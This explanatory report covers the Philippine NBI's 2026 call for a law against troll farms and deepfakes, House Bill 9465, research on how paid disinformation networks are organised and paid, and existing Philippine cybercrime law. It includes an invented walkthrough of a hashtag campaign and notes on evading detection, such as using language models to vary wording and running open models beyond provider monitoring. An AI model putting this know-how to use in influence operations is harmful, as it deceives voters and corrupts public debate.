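# The Philippine NBI's call for a law against troll farms and deepfakes

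## What did the NBI ask for, and what has Congress done?

On 23 May 2026 Melvin Matibag, director of the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation (NBI), told the Saturday News Forum in Quezon City that his agency had "no legal basis or legal cover to go after troll farms". He said the NBI, a Department of Justice agency roughly equivalent to the American FBI, would ask Congress for a law covering troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive media made with artificial intelligence. On 3 June the House of Representatives passed House Bill 9465 (HB 9465), the proposed Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, which addresses many of the same problems. The bill then stalled in the Senate.

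A troll farm is an organised, usually paid group that runs many accounts to push a message or attack a target while posing as ordinary users. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a wider term for accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. Disinformation is false information that people spread knowing it is false. A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

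Coordinated posting and false content overlap, but a troll farm can flood a politician's page with praise that makes no factual claim, and one person can post a deepfake without a troll farm. Matibag complained mostly about coordination, while the offences in HB 9465 depend on falsehood. Someone could therefore support a law against one and have doubts about a law against the other.

### The request

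INQUIRER.net's *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes* (2026) gives the fullest account of the forum. Matibag said that existing law lets the bureau act against cybercrimes such as scams but not against organised troll operations. He described these as coordinated behaviour meant to make one source or narrative look organic and widely accepted. He wanted a bill that would give the bureau a clear basis for pursuing them and "make monitoring this a law".

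A law that only defined a troll-farm offence would not necessarily authorise the monitoring that the NBI also requested. Police can investigate once they suspect a crime, but monitoring starts earlier, before there is a suspect or perhaps even an offence. Matibag gave no reported detail on what the monitoring would involve, whose accounts it would cover or whether a judge would have to approve it. He did say that the bureau was already buying tools to detect and fight such operations, before it had the law he said he needed.

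He asked for help reaching the networks behind fake accounts, but not for the power to remove the accounts themselves. The NBI already gets them taken down through Meta, which owns Facebook. By his count, more than 2,000 have been removed since he took office.

AI-generated media came up only when someone at the forum asked about it. Matibag answered that rules on videos and images that insert a real person into a scene or attribute a statement to them would also be "part of our proposal to Congress", citing privacy. This was the least developed part of the request, and it would protect the people depicted, while the rest was meant to protect viewers from deception.

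Matibag was tentative about the proposal. The newspapers all quote him as saying "we are probably proposing a bill". The Manila Times' *NBI seeks specific law to go after troll farms* (2026) notes that he spoke in a mixture of Filipino and English, which probably explains why the quotations differ slightly between newspapers. Manila Bulletin's *NBI seeks strong legal ground for 'search and destroy' operations* (2026) makes the plan sound more settled and more aggressive, but the article never quotes Matibag using the phrase "search and destroy", and its quotations are as tentative as the others.

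Only a senator or representative can file a bill in the Philippine Congress, so the NBI cannot file one itself. Matibag said the bureau would talk with lawmakers about how legislation could deal with AI, fake accounts and organised deception. No NBI draft appears to have become public, and no member of Congress appears to have announced one on the bureau's behalf. The bureau may have privately given a text to a congressional office or commented on existing bills. The request is on the public record only as a statement at a press forum, without proposed legal text.

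### The politics of that month

Matibag, a lawyer, had become director earlier in 2026. Under Rodrigo Duterte, president until 2022, he had headed the state-owned National Transmission Corporation and then, in the last months of Duterte's term, served as acting cabinet secretary. He now served under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., whose alliance with the Duterte family had since collapsed. In May 2026, NBI agents were deeply involved in the conflict between the two sides.

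On 11 May Senator Ronald dela Rosa returned to the Senate after an absence of about six months. He had been Duterte's national police chief, and the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest on charges of crimes against humanity in Duterte's war on drugs. NBI agents chased him in the Senate building, and the confrontation lasted until 13 May, when he left the premises, still at large. According to Newswav's *After coup, Senate committees get new chairmen*, the votes of dela Rosa and four senators who had left Vicente "Tito" Sotto's majority brought Alan Peter Cayetano to the 13 he needed, in a house of 24, to become Senate president.

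Ten days after that confrontation ended, the head of the NBI, which was involved in it, asked Congress, including this Senate, for authority to monitor political trolling. The Manila Bulletin placed his remarks amid growing concern about fake accounts and AI "during highly charged political controversies", though neither it nor INQUIRER.net quotes him linking the request to the dela Rosa affair. The timing may be a coincidence, but it still affects how senators from the Duterte side would hear the proposal.

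The request came two months into a government campaign against false content. Chua (2026) reports in *More moves to regulate online disinformation* that the Presidential Communications Office launched "Oplan Kontra Fake News" in March, a joint effort with major newspapers to counter false narratives, and later opened a desk where the public could report suspicious content. By May the office said it had referred several cases to the Department of Justice. This followed the arrest of a former broadcaster in a cyberlibel case over allegedly fabricated medical records of President Marcos. The authorities were therefore already using the cyberlibel law against some false content when Matibag asked for a new law to cover organised false content.

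### The House bill

A Philippine bill can start in either chamber of Congress. On first reading, the chamber reads out the title and sends the bill to a committee, and most bills get no further. The committee may hold hearings and may merge several similar bills into one substitute before it reports back. On second reading, the whole chamber debates the text, amends it and votes. On third reading, which the constitution requires to be on a separate day, members vote on the final text, which they can no longer change. The other chamber goes through the same steps with its own version. If the two versions differ, a conference committee from both chambers reconciles them, and both chambers must approve the result. The president then signs the bill, vetoes it or lets it become law by leaving it unsigned for 30 days.

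The House had a bill on troll farms, House Bill 11178, in 2024, well before Matibag raised the issue. It lapsed when that Congress ended in mid-2025, as all unfinished bills do. Representative Ferdinand Alexander "Sandro" Marcos filed an anti-fake-news bill in the 20th Congress later in 2025. He is the president's eldest son and the House majority leader, so the bill started with an advantage over most others.

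The Manila Times' *Marcos Jr. advocates for a balanced anti-fake news law* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the president asked for a "balanced" measure on fake news and digital disinformation at a meeting of the Legislative-Executive Development Advisory Council (LEDAC), where the president and the leaders of Congress agree on priority bills. He wanted it on the list of measures to pass by June. By 11 March, the House committees on information technology and public information had set up a working group to write a substitute bill, according to Manila Bulletin's *Villafuerte hails PCO move to tap legacy media* (2026).

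The substitute was HB 9465. Bulatlat's *Swift dev't of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026), which covers the bill's last days in the House, reports that it merged 16 bills, including Sandro Marcos's. On 26 May, the committee report went to the Committee on Rules and entered the official business of the House, and the House passed the bill on second reading. Bulatlat, an alternative news site, discloses at the end of the article that it belongs to a media network that opposes the bill. Human Rights Watch, which also opposes the bill, gives the same date for the second reading in *Philippines false information bill open to abuse* (2026).

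Second reading is the stage at which the full House can amend a bill, and here it began and ended on the day the committee's text arrived. Members who had not sat on the committees or the working group had very little time to find and fix a badly drawn definition. But the subject was hardly new to them, since the bill had been a declared priority for more than three months and a working group had been on the text since at least March. The complaint about haste is fair for the floor debate but weaker for the whole process.

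The House gave the bill final approval on 3 June, its last night before adjourning, by 286 votes to 3 with 7 abstentions. Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026) names Lordan Suan, chairman of the House public information committee, as the sponsor and Sandro Marcos as a principal author. The bill would make it a crime to knowingly spread, finance or direct false information with intent to cause serious harm, and would put new duties on digital platforms. Speaker Faustino Dy III said it was aimed at deliberate and coordinated deception and would not punish dissent, journalism or honest mistakes. Bulatlat reports that Sarah Jane Elago of the Gabriela Women's Party, one of the three who voted no, agreed that disinformation was a problem but thought the bill's reliance on an intent to cause "verifiable public harm" left it open to abuse.

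The House was on course to vote on HB 9465 at about this time whatever the NBI said, because the president had set the June target in February and the working group was drafting by March. Matibag spoke on a Saturday, and the bill cleared second reading the following Tuesday. Press accounts of the forum don't report him mentioning the bill, and accounts of the House vote don't mention him. It is a little odd that the head of the NBI spoke of "probably proposing a bill" on troll farms when a priority bill on the subject was three days from a House vote. His reported remarks don't explain this. He may have thought the House bill didn't give him what he needed, monitoring in particular, or he may not have been following it.

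### The Senate

The Senate took up the subject before it received the House bill. On 15 December 2025, its Committee on Public Information and Mass Media heard several proposals about fake news, coordinated trolling and social media algorithms. UNTV's *Senate launches aggressive push to combat disinformation* (2025) lists Senate Bills 191 and 1441, both by Sotto, and Senate Bill 1490, Robin Padilla's bill on troll farms. The committee met again on 11 February 2026, this time with representatives of the platforms. UNTV's *Senators urge tech giants to join war on fake news* (2026) describes senators pressing the companies to take more responsibility and cooperate with the government.

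After Cayetano took over the Senate in May, the committee went to Padilla. On 26 May, the day HB 9465 cleared second reading in the House, ten of the eleven minority senators walked out of a session over a proposal to let absent colleagues vote remotely. VERA Files' *Cayetano did not resign as Senate president* reports that the Senate could not hold sessions on 1 and 2 June because Cayetano's faction stayed away. On 3 June, the day the House gave HB 9465 final approval, the senators who did attend elected Sherwin Gatchalian acting president. Cayetano called it an "illegal coup d'état", but the presidential palace and the House both recognised Gatchalian. With the Senate's leadership in dispute, the president's June target was out of reach.

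Cayetano eventually conceded, and on 17 June the Senate reorganised its committees with 13 senators present. Eighteen committees, including Public Information and Mass Media, still had no leaders or members (Ramirez, 2026, *Gatchalian-led Senate completes shakeup of powerful committees*).

Reports conflict on whether Padilla regained the chair of the public information committee. Mitra (2026), in *Cayetano announces minority bloc committee leadership*, reports for the radio network DZRH that on 29 July the minority bloc, which now included Padilla, filled several of the vacant chairs and that Padilla got the committee back. But on 10 August Cepeda (2026), in *Fake news bill in Philippines*, wrote in the Straits Times that the committee had had no new chairman since the June upheaval and had yet to start discussing the disinformation bills, which were "in limbo". DZRH's report is more likely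 to be right about the chair, because it covers a single session on the day it took place and lists the appointments by committee. The Straits Times article mentions the vacancy only in passing and may be describing the situation in June. However, no second report confirms Padilla's election.

The statement that the committee had not begun discussing the bills is also hard to reconcile with the December and February hearings. It is plausible if it refers to the committee as it stood after June, because nobody has reported a hearing under the new leadership and HB 9465 did not exist in its present form at the time of the earlier hearings.

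If Padilla does hold the chair, the president's priority bill, which bears the name of the president's son, depends on a committee led by a senator from the opposing bloc. That would be harder to resolve than a vacancy, which a Senate majority can fill quickly. The bill could still advance, since Padilla wrote a troll-farm bill himself and Sotto, who wrote two of the other proposals, is back in the majority. But the committee has its own texts to work from and no obligation to prefer the House's.

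Opponents of the House bill used the delay to campaign against it. Cepeda reports that a coalition of civil society groups published a joint position paper against the bill on 25 July, and that 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists signed a separate statement led by the Movement for Media Safety Philippines. On 27 July, Sandro Marcos told reporters that the opponents' concerns were "actually very valid", but insisted that the aim was not to censor anyone. In the remarks Cepeda quotes, he did not offer any change to the text.

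HB 9465 was awaiting Senate approval on 2 September 2026, according to the latest dated statement of its status, CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026). In it, the international civil society alliance interviews Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, who says that three other bills are pending in the Senate committee. One would let the Office of Cybercrime in the Department of Justice, the NBI's parent department, order platforms to block or take down content. She reads its test of harm as much looser than HB 9465's. Earlier that summer, Chua found that several proposals before Congress would treat journalists as aggravating offenders, liable to the maximum penalty. A law that came out of a conference committee might therefore be harsher or milder than the House bill.

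No Senate committee report or floor vote on the bill from between September and early December has come to light. The closest newer evidence is indirect. On 7 November, a radio programme asked Jesus Crispin Remulla, the Ombudsman, who investigates and prosecutes corruption by officials, whether dealing with fake accounts and disinformation required legislation. Magbanua (2026) reports in *Remulla takes on FB, mulls tough regulation* that he said existing laws such as libel could serve but something more specific was needed. His answer was similar to what Matibag had said in May, and it suggests that Congress had not passed such a law in the meantime.

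By early November, the Senate's disorder no longer fully explained the delay to HB 9465, because other social media legislation was further along. Congress was preparing to reconcile two bills on children's access to online platforms, according to Interaksyon's *Lawmakers urged to balance child online safety with digital rights* (2026). For HB 9465 to reach that stage, the Senate committee still had to report a bill and the full Senate had to pass it on second and third reading. There is no urgent deadline, since the 20th Congress sits until mid-2028 and the House does not have to vote again on its own version before then.

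## How do troll farms work in the Philippines, and what does AI add?

Media researchers Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes found advertising and public relations people running deceptive campaigns for politicians as a sideline, with freelancers and office juniors carrying them out. The two had begun in December 2016 with a question about "digital sweatshops" doing outsourced political work, which is roughly the room full of people at computers that the phrase "troll farm" suggests. After a year they had no evidence of any such sweatshops. Other researchers still start from their published account, *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018).

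Ong and Cabañes interviewed 20 people who did this work: six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts. They began with contacts in advertising, who introduced them to lower-level staff. They also watched more than 20 Facebook groups, pages and Twitter accounts from rival camps. Some interviewees gave them passwords to fake accounts, so the researchers could compare what people said with what they had posted. A search that begins in advertising tends to find advertising people at the top, and the interviewees kept quiet about who financed the campaigns. The study therefore provides much better evidence of how the work is organised than of how much of it there is.

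### From client to crowd

A campaign starts when a politician, or someone acting for one, hires a strategist, usually a senior person at a small local agency that also handles household brands. The strategist writes the kind of plan those brands would get, with an objective, core messages and a schedule, and then recruits everyone else. One strategist said that her corporate clients were fussy, but a veteran politician running for president couldn't be bothered to scrutinise the objectives she had drafted.

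The anonymous influencers come next. They run pages with 50,000 to 2 million followers that post jokes, inspirational quotes or celebrity news, and they occasionally slip in a political message without saying it was paid for. Most have day jobs, often in IT or marketing. They give the strategist a large audience that came for other reasons, which a new fake account can't provide.

The operators of fake accounts do the dullest work, posting scripted comments in community groups and under news stories, and liking and sharing the influencers' posts to make a message appear to have support it doesn't yet have. For the more important accounts, the strategist writes a "brand bible", a manual on the invented person's background, habits and opinions, so that several operators can share one account. The manual doesn't always keep them consistent. One strategist had created a classy, well-educated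 woman with a bikini photo, but an operator on another shift broke character by captioning a beach picture with the ungrammatical "I'm so relax".

Some operators are freelancers who earn a daily rate for meeting a quota of posts. Others are junior staff in a politician's office who get no extra pay for the work. One new graduate, whom Ong and Cabañes call Risa, had to run fake accounts for a mayoral candidate. Her colleagues' accounts, with overtly sexual profile pictures, attracted 500 new friends, while hers had 20, and the researchers suspected she was sabotaging it. They also heard of offices run rather like call centres, some of them in politicians' home provinces, but had not yet interviewed anyone from one. Troll farms in the literal sense therefore probably exist, though the study can't show how common they are.

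The last people in the chain are real supporters, who see what looks like a wave of enthusiasm or anger and join in. The client wants this, but by then the strategist has lost much of the control over the message. Influencers compete for likes and sometimes get them in ways nobody ordered. In *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines*, Ong describes a campaign meant to discredit a news organisation, in which a misogynistic meme about one of its journalists went viral instead. He also found that workers didn't always know how their task served the client, and that none of them considered themselves trolls. They used that word for other people, often the politician's genuine fans.

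Later research supports this outline but changes many of the details. Gaw, Agonos and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations as Brokerage*, interviewed 22 people who had done paid work of this kind, mostly around the 2022 election. The teams had become more specialised, with troll managers, data analysts and an established routine that new staff could learn quickly. A political intermediary now usually stood between the politician and the team's leader. The content had also shifted from attacks and fabrication towards praise. One strategist's team made a video presenting a candidate as the second coming of Manuel Quezon, a revered former president whom he resembled. The strategist described this as stupid but necessary.

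*Chasing the Wind* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) describes a similar shift away from plain falsehood. Campaigns relied on prominent influencers in 2016 and moved to smaller ones in 2019, after civil society groups pressed platforms and officials to act against the big accounts. By 2022 operators were mixing true claims with insinuation. Senator Imee Marcos, the sister of the future president, released comic skits about a character named "Len-Len", an obvious reference to his rival Leni Robredo. The skits drew on years of false stories about Robredo without necessarily repeating any of them as fact.

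The same researchers did six months of fieldwork before the 2025 midterm elections. In Laoag, a city loyal to the Marcos family, they found groups of local video bloggers who shared out jobs and arranged deals with campaigns, as PR agencies do elsewhere. A common regional identity let people coordinate without formal contracts. These groups don't fit easily into the definition of a troll farm, because the bloggers post under their own names, many really support the politicians they promote, and only some of their posts are paid.

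### How the money moves

Strategists in the 2018 study paid influencers on the same project different amounts based on their likes and reposts, and promised the best performers extras such as the latest iPhone. By 2022, fees ranged from several thousand pesos to millions, according to PressOne.PH's *Top candidates in 2022 elections spent P1.5B on political influencers*. Influencers willing to switch camps could charge more.

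Fake accounts are cheap by comparison. A troll manager told Gaw and Agonos's team that he tracked 50 accounts in a spreadsheet, registered them with SIM cards and checked their messages on a burner phone. He spaced out new accounts so that Facebook wouldn't notice. He valued 500 accounts at about 100,000 pesos, or 200 pesos each. The total is around $1,800, and the article's figure of $5,600 looks like a conversion error.

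The payment arrangements make it hard to connect this work to a politician. Gaw and colleagues found that people hired by the official campaign or an agency signed a temporary contract and drew a salary under a cover job title, while those who came in through other intermediaries signed nothing. One strategist described "make-believe firms" that act as agents for the campaign and close when the job is over. Their staff talk to each other through dummy accounts, don't share an office and never deal with the client. Any records that exist may therefore show a real salary for a fictitious job, or a payment to a company that no longer exists.

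Local campaigns leave even less evidence. Influencers in Laoag received cash or digital gifts such as Facebook Stars, tokens that viewers buy and send to a creator. Lanuza and colleagues found little they could use in Meta's public library of political advertisements, because most of the sponsored posts ran on personal or entertainment pages that nobody had registered as political.

A complaint that reached the NBI shortly before Matibag's request depends on this missing link. *NBI probes PGMN over alleged disinformation, paid political content in 2025 elections* (Amor, 2026) reports that a former congressman accused Peanut Gallery Media Network, an online outlet, of publishing misleading videos about him before the 2025 vote. He asked the NBI to find out whether anyone had paid for them. His complaint is only an allegation, and the videos alone could not show whether anyone had.

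*Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that spending on covert influencers in the presidential and vice-presidential races was between 600 million and 1.5 billion pesos (about $11 million to $27 million). The lower figure assumes that many influencers were on a retainer, and the higher one that they charged by the post. Both figures are modelled from interviews and observed posting because there are no financial records to add up, and they exclude what influencers earn from the platforms.

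Income from platforms can give people a reason to spread disinformation even if no politician hires them. After police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to the International Criminal Court, YouTubers who spread false stories about the case could earn up to 20,000 pesos a day, according to a calculation by the news site Rappler. *Rewriting reality* (2025), a review of the year by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), cites the figure.

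### An illustrative order

This example is invented, but its steps come from the interviews. A governor is under attack for slow relief work after a typhoon. Her chief of staff phones a strategist, and they agree on a price. A newly registered company bills a friendly businessman for "event support", so the governor's name appears nowhere.

The strategist decides to change the subject instead of answering the criticism. She writes a hashtag thanking the governor for sending rescue crews, books ten influencers and tells a troll manager to get 400 accounts ready. At six o'clock the influencers post, each in their own style, one with a joke and another with a photo of a shirtless actor. Over the next half hour the 400 accounts like all the influencers' posts and use the hashtag three times each, for a total of 1,200 posts. Some of the influencers' followers find the posts funny or moving, and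 2,500 of them join in.

Trending lists favour topics that grow suddenly, so the hashtag gets onto the list. The strategist's team also spreads a near-identical misspelling of the critics' hashtag, which splits the critics' posts between two versions, so both rank lower. The next morning a radio station reports that people online are thanking the governor. The accounts cost 80,000 pesos at the troll manager's price. About two thirds of the posts came from unpaid people, and nobody said anything false, because the governor did send rescue crews.

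The timing is realistic. One of Ong and Cabañes's strategists won a contract by telling a prospective client to go online at 6 pm and making a hashtag trend worldwide while he watched. Strategists also use the misspelling trick, which they call "signal scrambling".

Such campaigns are much harder to recognise from outside. In 2016 Ong and Cabañes followed #IlibingNa, a campaign to bury the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in the national heroes' cemetery. It had the stages they had learned to expect, including coordinated hashtags and attacks on opponents. One Facebook post mocking Robredo, who opposed the burial, got more than 28,000 shares and a million video views. But the researchers could say only that the campaign resembled a commissioned one, because Marcos has many sincere admirers who would have shared the same things without being paid.

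### Measuring the scale

That difficulty affects nearly every number on the subject. For the 2022 election, Gaw and Bunquin's team scored influencer accounts on 18 indicators covering their networks, behaviour and content. They found about 1,425 with several signs of covert campaigning: 587 on YouTube, 544 on TikTok, 207 on Facebook and 87 on Twitter. The researchers presume that someone commissioned these accounts, but the indicators can't prove that anyone paid them.

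The most widely reported figures for 2025 came from Cyabra, an Israeli company whose software looks for fake accounts. Reuters reported them in a story that Interaksyon ran as *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippine election* (2025). Cyabra examined 1,890 X profiles discussing Duterte's arrest and judged about a third of them fake, mostly praising him and attacking the court. It also judged 37% of 2,154 profiles discussing the coming midterms to be fake, and these expressed views across the political spectrum. Among 3,033 profiles discussing the administration-backed coalition, it judged about 45% fake. Cyabra says the usual share in heated online debates worldwide is 7% to 10%.

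Cyabra's data on the arrest suggest that the fake networks had less influence than its chief executive implied when he said they "shaped the conversation". The fake accounts, a third of the sample, wrote over 1,300 of some 5,500 posts and comments, or roughly a quarter. These drew about 7,000 likes, comments and shares, around five per post, and some of those may have come from other fake accounts. The figure of 11.8 million views is an estimate of how many the posts could have had.

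X was also a minor channel for this story. VERA Files' *Duterte arrest sparks disinformation surge, spinning tales in his favor* cites figures from Tsek.ph, a fact-checking coalition, showing that 73% of false claims about the arrest appeared on Facebook, 43% on TikTok and only 17% on X. Most claims appeared on more than one platform. Cyabra's one-third figure comes from a sample of X profiles, so there is no good reason to apply it to Facebook.

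This kind of detection can miss fake accounts run by people and flag genuine supporters. Cyabra relies on behavioural signals such as simultaneous posting, identical text and posting faster than a person could, which should catch automated accounts well. But the strategists in Ong and Cabañes's study dismissed bots as "stupid and obvious" and preferred people, whose accounts would be easier to miss. Loyal fans can also look suspicious because they post so often. An influencer who managed others told the researchers that true supporters of the candidate wrote 30 to 50 posts a day, while those who were only in it for the money wrote five. Reuters gives no error rate for Cyabra's method, and the company said it had not traced where the accounts came from, though it thought a single source was likely.

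Internal documents are better evidence, but they exist for only one case. Rappler obtained them for a 3.7-million-peso operation that ran fake accounts posing as Filipino teachers, government employees and construction workers to spread messages favourable to Beijing. A senator had told a hearing in April 2025 that the Chinese embassy had hired a marketing firm in Makati, Manila's business district, for such work.

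Troll operators work for both the administration and the opposition. Of the 22 people Gaw and Agonos's team interviewed, nine had worked for the side of the then Duterte administration, six for the opposition and five for more than one camp, while two didn't say. The camps may not benefit equally, though. *How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom*, from the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility (CMFR), notes that researchers and fact-checkers widely identified Ferdinand Marcos Jr. as a main beneficiary of disinformation in 2022. In 2025 Tsek.ph found that slightly over 80% of the deceptive narratives about Duterte's arrest favoured him. That figure covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, about an event that gave his supporters an obvious reason to post, so it doesn't measure how the two camps compare over the whole year.

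Filipinos' concern about disinformation reached a record 67% in 2025, and they named political actors as its main source, according to PCIJ's account of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*. These opinions can't show who produces false content, but they match what the strategists say about their clients. The report's 2026 edition helps explain why campaigns want influencers. According to Chua, 36% of Filipinos get content from creators who focus on news, and 46% from creators who mainly cover other topics but sometimes discuss current events.

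It is unclear whether this propaganda changes people's minds. PCIJ says that "sustained propaganda paid off", and cites a late-2025 poll in which trust in President Marcos fell while trust in Vice President Sara Duterte recovered. But the poll came after months of a huge corruption scandal over flood-control projects, which could have hurt Marcos on its own.

### What AI changes

The clearest account of AI in this business comes from OpenAI, which could see how the users worked with ChatGPT. In *Operation "High Five"* (2025), OpenAI describes banning accounts that it connected to Comm&Sense Inc., a Philippine marketing company. The users first asked ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer, in English and in Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog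 and English. Most of the comments praised President Marcos or criticised Sara Duterte. Finally, the users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the operation, with statistics. Comm&Sense had not replied to a request for comment when the Philippine Daily Inquirer published its story, which Asia News Network also ran as *OpenAI bans Philippine users behind pro-government drive*.

Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation had set up. On Facebook, the comments appeared under mainstream outlets' news reports. OpenAI counted thousands of comments at least, but none of those it found had ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none. It placed the operation in the second category of an impact scale, meaning that the operation was active on several platforms but there was little sign that real people had engaged with it.

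Likes are an imperfect measure of the operation's influence. According to the users' prompts, the aim on Facebook was to flood the comment sections, and a reader who scrolls past forty comments praising the president may form an impression without liking any of them. OpenAI judged that the flooding was at best partly successful. The operation's volume is known, but nobody measured how many people read the comments, so its effect on readers is unknown.

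AI reduces the cost of writing posts, but people still have to open the accounts, keep them running and decide what the client needs. The troll manager's prices suggest that this work was already cheap. AI's ability to vary the wording of posts may matter more than the savings. In March 2025 the news site Philstar.com identified about 200 Facebook accounts and pages because they had posted identical messages calling Duterte's arrest a kidnapping. A language model can make the same point in 200 different ways, which a search for copied text would not detect.

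AI adds synthetic video, which the old workforce could not easily make. Philstar.com also found a TikTok campaign that used more than a dozen AI-generated videos in which senior politicians appeared to confess to corruption in the flood-control scandal. Such deepfakes need the person's voice as well as their face, and voice-cloning software can imitate a politician's voice from the many recordings available. The campaign also used an older method, posting thousands of throwaway comments under the videos to make them look popular. PCIJ says this led TikTok's algorithm to recommend them to real users. That is plausible, since recommendation systems respond to engagement, but PCIJ gives no figure for how many real users saw the videos.

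Other AI-generated videos showed street interviews in which invented passers-by praised the Dutertes. These went viral in 2025, and Senator dela Rosa and Sebastian Duterte, the mayor of Davao City, shared one of them. The videos present invented people as members of the public, as fake accounts have always done in text. They are not deepfakes in the usual sense, because they don't misuse anyone's likeness.

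All these cases date from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI could describe High Five in such detail only because the firm typed its instructions into a service that OpenAI runs. OpenAI believes the same people tried several times to get back in after the ban. They could instead have downloaded an open model and run it on their own machines, where no AI company would see the prompts. An investigator would then have only the comments to work from, and ten-word comments in casual Taglish reveal very little about who wrote them or whether AI did.

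## Does the NBI lack the power to pursue troll farms?

The NBI can already pursue a troll farm that swindles people, steals a real person's identity, libels someone or spreads false news that may endanger public order. But Philippine law has no offence specifically for running a network of fake accounts. Matibag's claim of "no legal basis" is therefore too broad if he meant troll farms in general, though he accepted that the bureau could already act against scams. According to Manila Bulletin, these include love scams that grew out of the country's collapsed offshore gambling operations.

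### The existing offences

The *Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012*, the main Philippine law on computer crime, makes the NBI and the national police responsible for enforcing it. The Revised Penal Code and the rules of the Commission on Elections (Comelec) contain other offences that could apply to a troll farm.

| Offence | What it covers | Penalty for doing it online |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-related forgery | Creating inauthentic data so that others treat it as genuine for legal purposes, or knowingly using such data dishonestly | 6 to 12 years in prison, a fine of at least 200,000 pesos, or both |
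| Computer-related fraud | Entering, changing or deleting data without authority, or interfering with a computer system, with fraudulent intent | The same, or one degree lower if there is no damage yet |
| Computer-related identity theft | Acquiring or using another person's or company's identifying information without right | The same, or one degree lower if there is no damage yet |
| Online libel | Publicly and maliciously accusing an identifiable person of something discreditable | About 4 to 8 years, a fine, or both |
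| False news (Article 154) | Publishing as news false news that may endanger public order or damage the interest or credit of the State | 6 months to 6 years, and a fine |
| Election disinformation | Misusing social media or AI for disinformation in the 2025 elections | 1 to 6 years |

The prison terms for online libel and false news are longer than those in the penal code. Section 6 of the Cybercrime Prevention Act raises the penalty for any existing crime by one degree on the code's scale of punishments when the offender uses information technology, but it doesn't make any lawful act a crime. For false news, the increase takes the maximum prison term from six months to six years.

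Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code is the nearest thing the Philippines has to a general law against fake news. It dates from the original code of 1930, according to VERA Files, which corrected a 2017 headline announcing that spreading fake news was "now a crime". Congress had only raised the fines that year, through *An act adjusting the amount or the value of property and damage*. Rappler reports that the fine for a false news offence went from 200 to 1,000 pesos to 40,000 to 200,000. The article's wording doesn't require the publisher to know that the news is false, although a court might interpret it that way. *Fake News under the Revised Penal Code*, by the law firm PNL Law, explains that the article also doesn't cover false stories that harm only private individuals, which fall under libel or other laws.

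Libel is harder to prove when the target is a public figure. Courts presume malice when the target is a private person, but for a public figure the prosecution must prove that the author knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Antonio Carpio, a retired Supreme Court justice, told senators in 2021 that this is why officials don't usually file libel cases, according to the Senate's *Committee Report* (2022) on criminal law and social media. However, *Pulong Duterte files libel raps vs. NBI chief, journalists* (Orcullo, 2026) reports that Representative Paolo Duterte filed libel and cyberlibel complaints in October over reports that he had received 100 million pesos. Matibag was among the people he accused.

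Only the election rules mention AI. Comelec (2024) issued Resolution 11064 for the 2025 elections, and its chairman, George Garcia, said it had chosen to regulate AI rather than ban it, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI in election campaigns?* (2024). The resolution treats misuse for disinformation as an offence under Section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code. That 1985 section concerns false and alarming reports meant to disrupt an election or confuse voters about how it will run, so it does not fit a false story about a candidate well. Comelec originally wanted campaigners who weren't candidates to register their accounts, but in November 2024 it exempted private individuals and entities, The Manila Times (2024) reported. Rules for the 2025 elections gave the NBI little to use against ordinary political trolling a year later.

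### The Disini ruling

Journalists, lawyers, bloggers and activists challenged the Cybercrime Prevention Act soon after it passed, and the Supreme Court suspended it in October 2012. In *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), the Court upheld most of the law, including the identity theft offence, the higher penalties for online crimes, and the power to make companies preserve data and, with a warrant, disclose it. It also upheld the online libel offence, but only for the original author of a post.

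The Court struck down Section 19, which let the Department of Justice block online material after its own initial finding that the material broke the law. The Solicitor General, who was defending the act, conceded that this might be unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that files and posts can be their author's property, so blocking them is a seizure that requires a judge's warrant. They can also be speech, and the Court said that an official who suppressed speech because he thought it illegal would be "judge, jury, and executioner all rolled into one". Section 19 required none of the tests that courts apply to limits on speech, such as whether the speech creates a clear and present danger. Together with Section 6, it could have applied to material that broke any penal law.

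The Court struck down the offence of aiding or abetting libel because it thought the offence was so vague that it would frighten internet users out of discussing public affairs. In the Court's example, Nestor puts up a poster in an office that reads "Armand is a thief!", and Roger writes "I like this!" on it. Nestor could be charged with libel, but Roger could not, because he didn't write the poster. The Court saw people who like or share a libellous post in much the same way. Someone who adds a new accusation in a comment, such as that Armand beats his wife, still counts as an author. Aiding fraud, forgery or identity theft remains a crime.

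In a troll farm, an operator who writes a new libel is therefore liable for it, and a strategist who writes one for others to post probably is too. Operators who only like and share it are not liable for aiding it, even if they are paid to do so from 400 accounts. The Court was thinking of ordinary users, whose reactions it called "knee-jerk sentiments", a description that hardly fits paid amplification. It noted that Congress had not specified how responsible different users are, which leaves room for a narrower law on paid amplification.

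Another part of the ruling limits the monitoring powers Matibag wants. Section 12 had let the police collect traffic data in real time "with due cause". These data show where a message came from, where it went and when, but not its content. The Court accepted that investigators need them because offenders can move from one computer to another. But it found that enough traffic data, pooled together, can reveal a person's associations and political affiliations. "Due cause" did not tie the collection to any particular crime, and the police would have chosen the targets themselves. The Court compared this to a general search warrant, which the constitution prohibits, and struck the section down. A new monitoring law would need much tighter limits to be upheld, though the ruling does not stop NBI agents from reading public posts.

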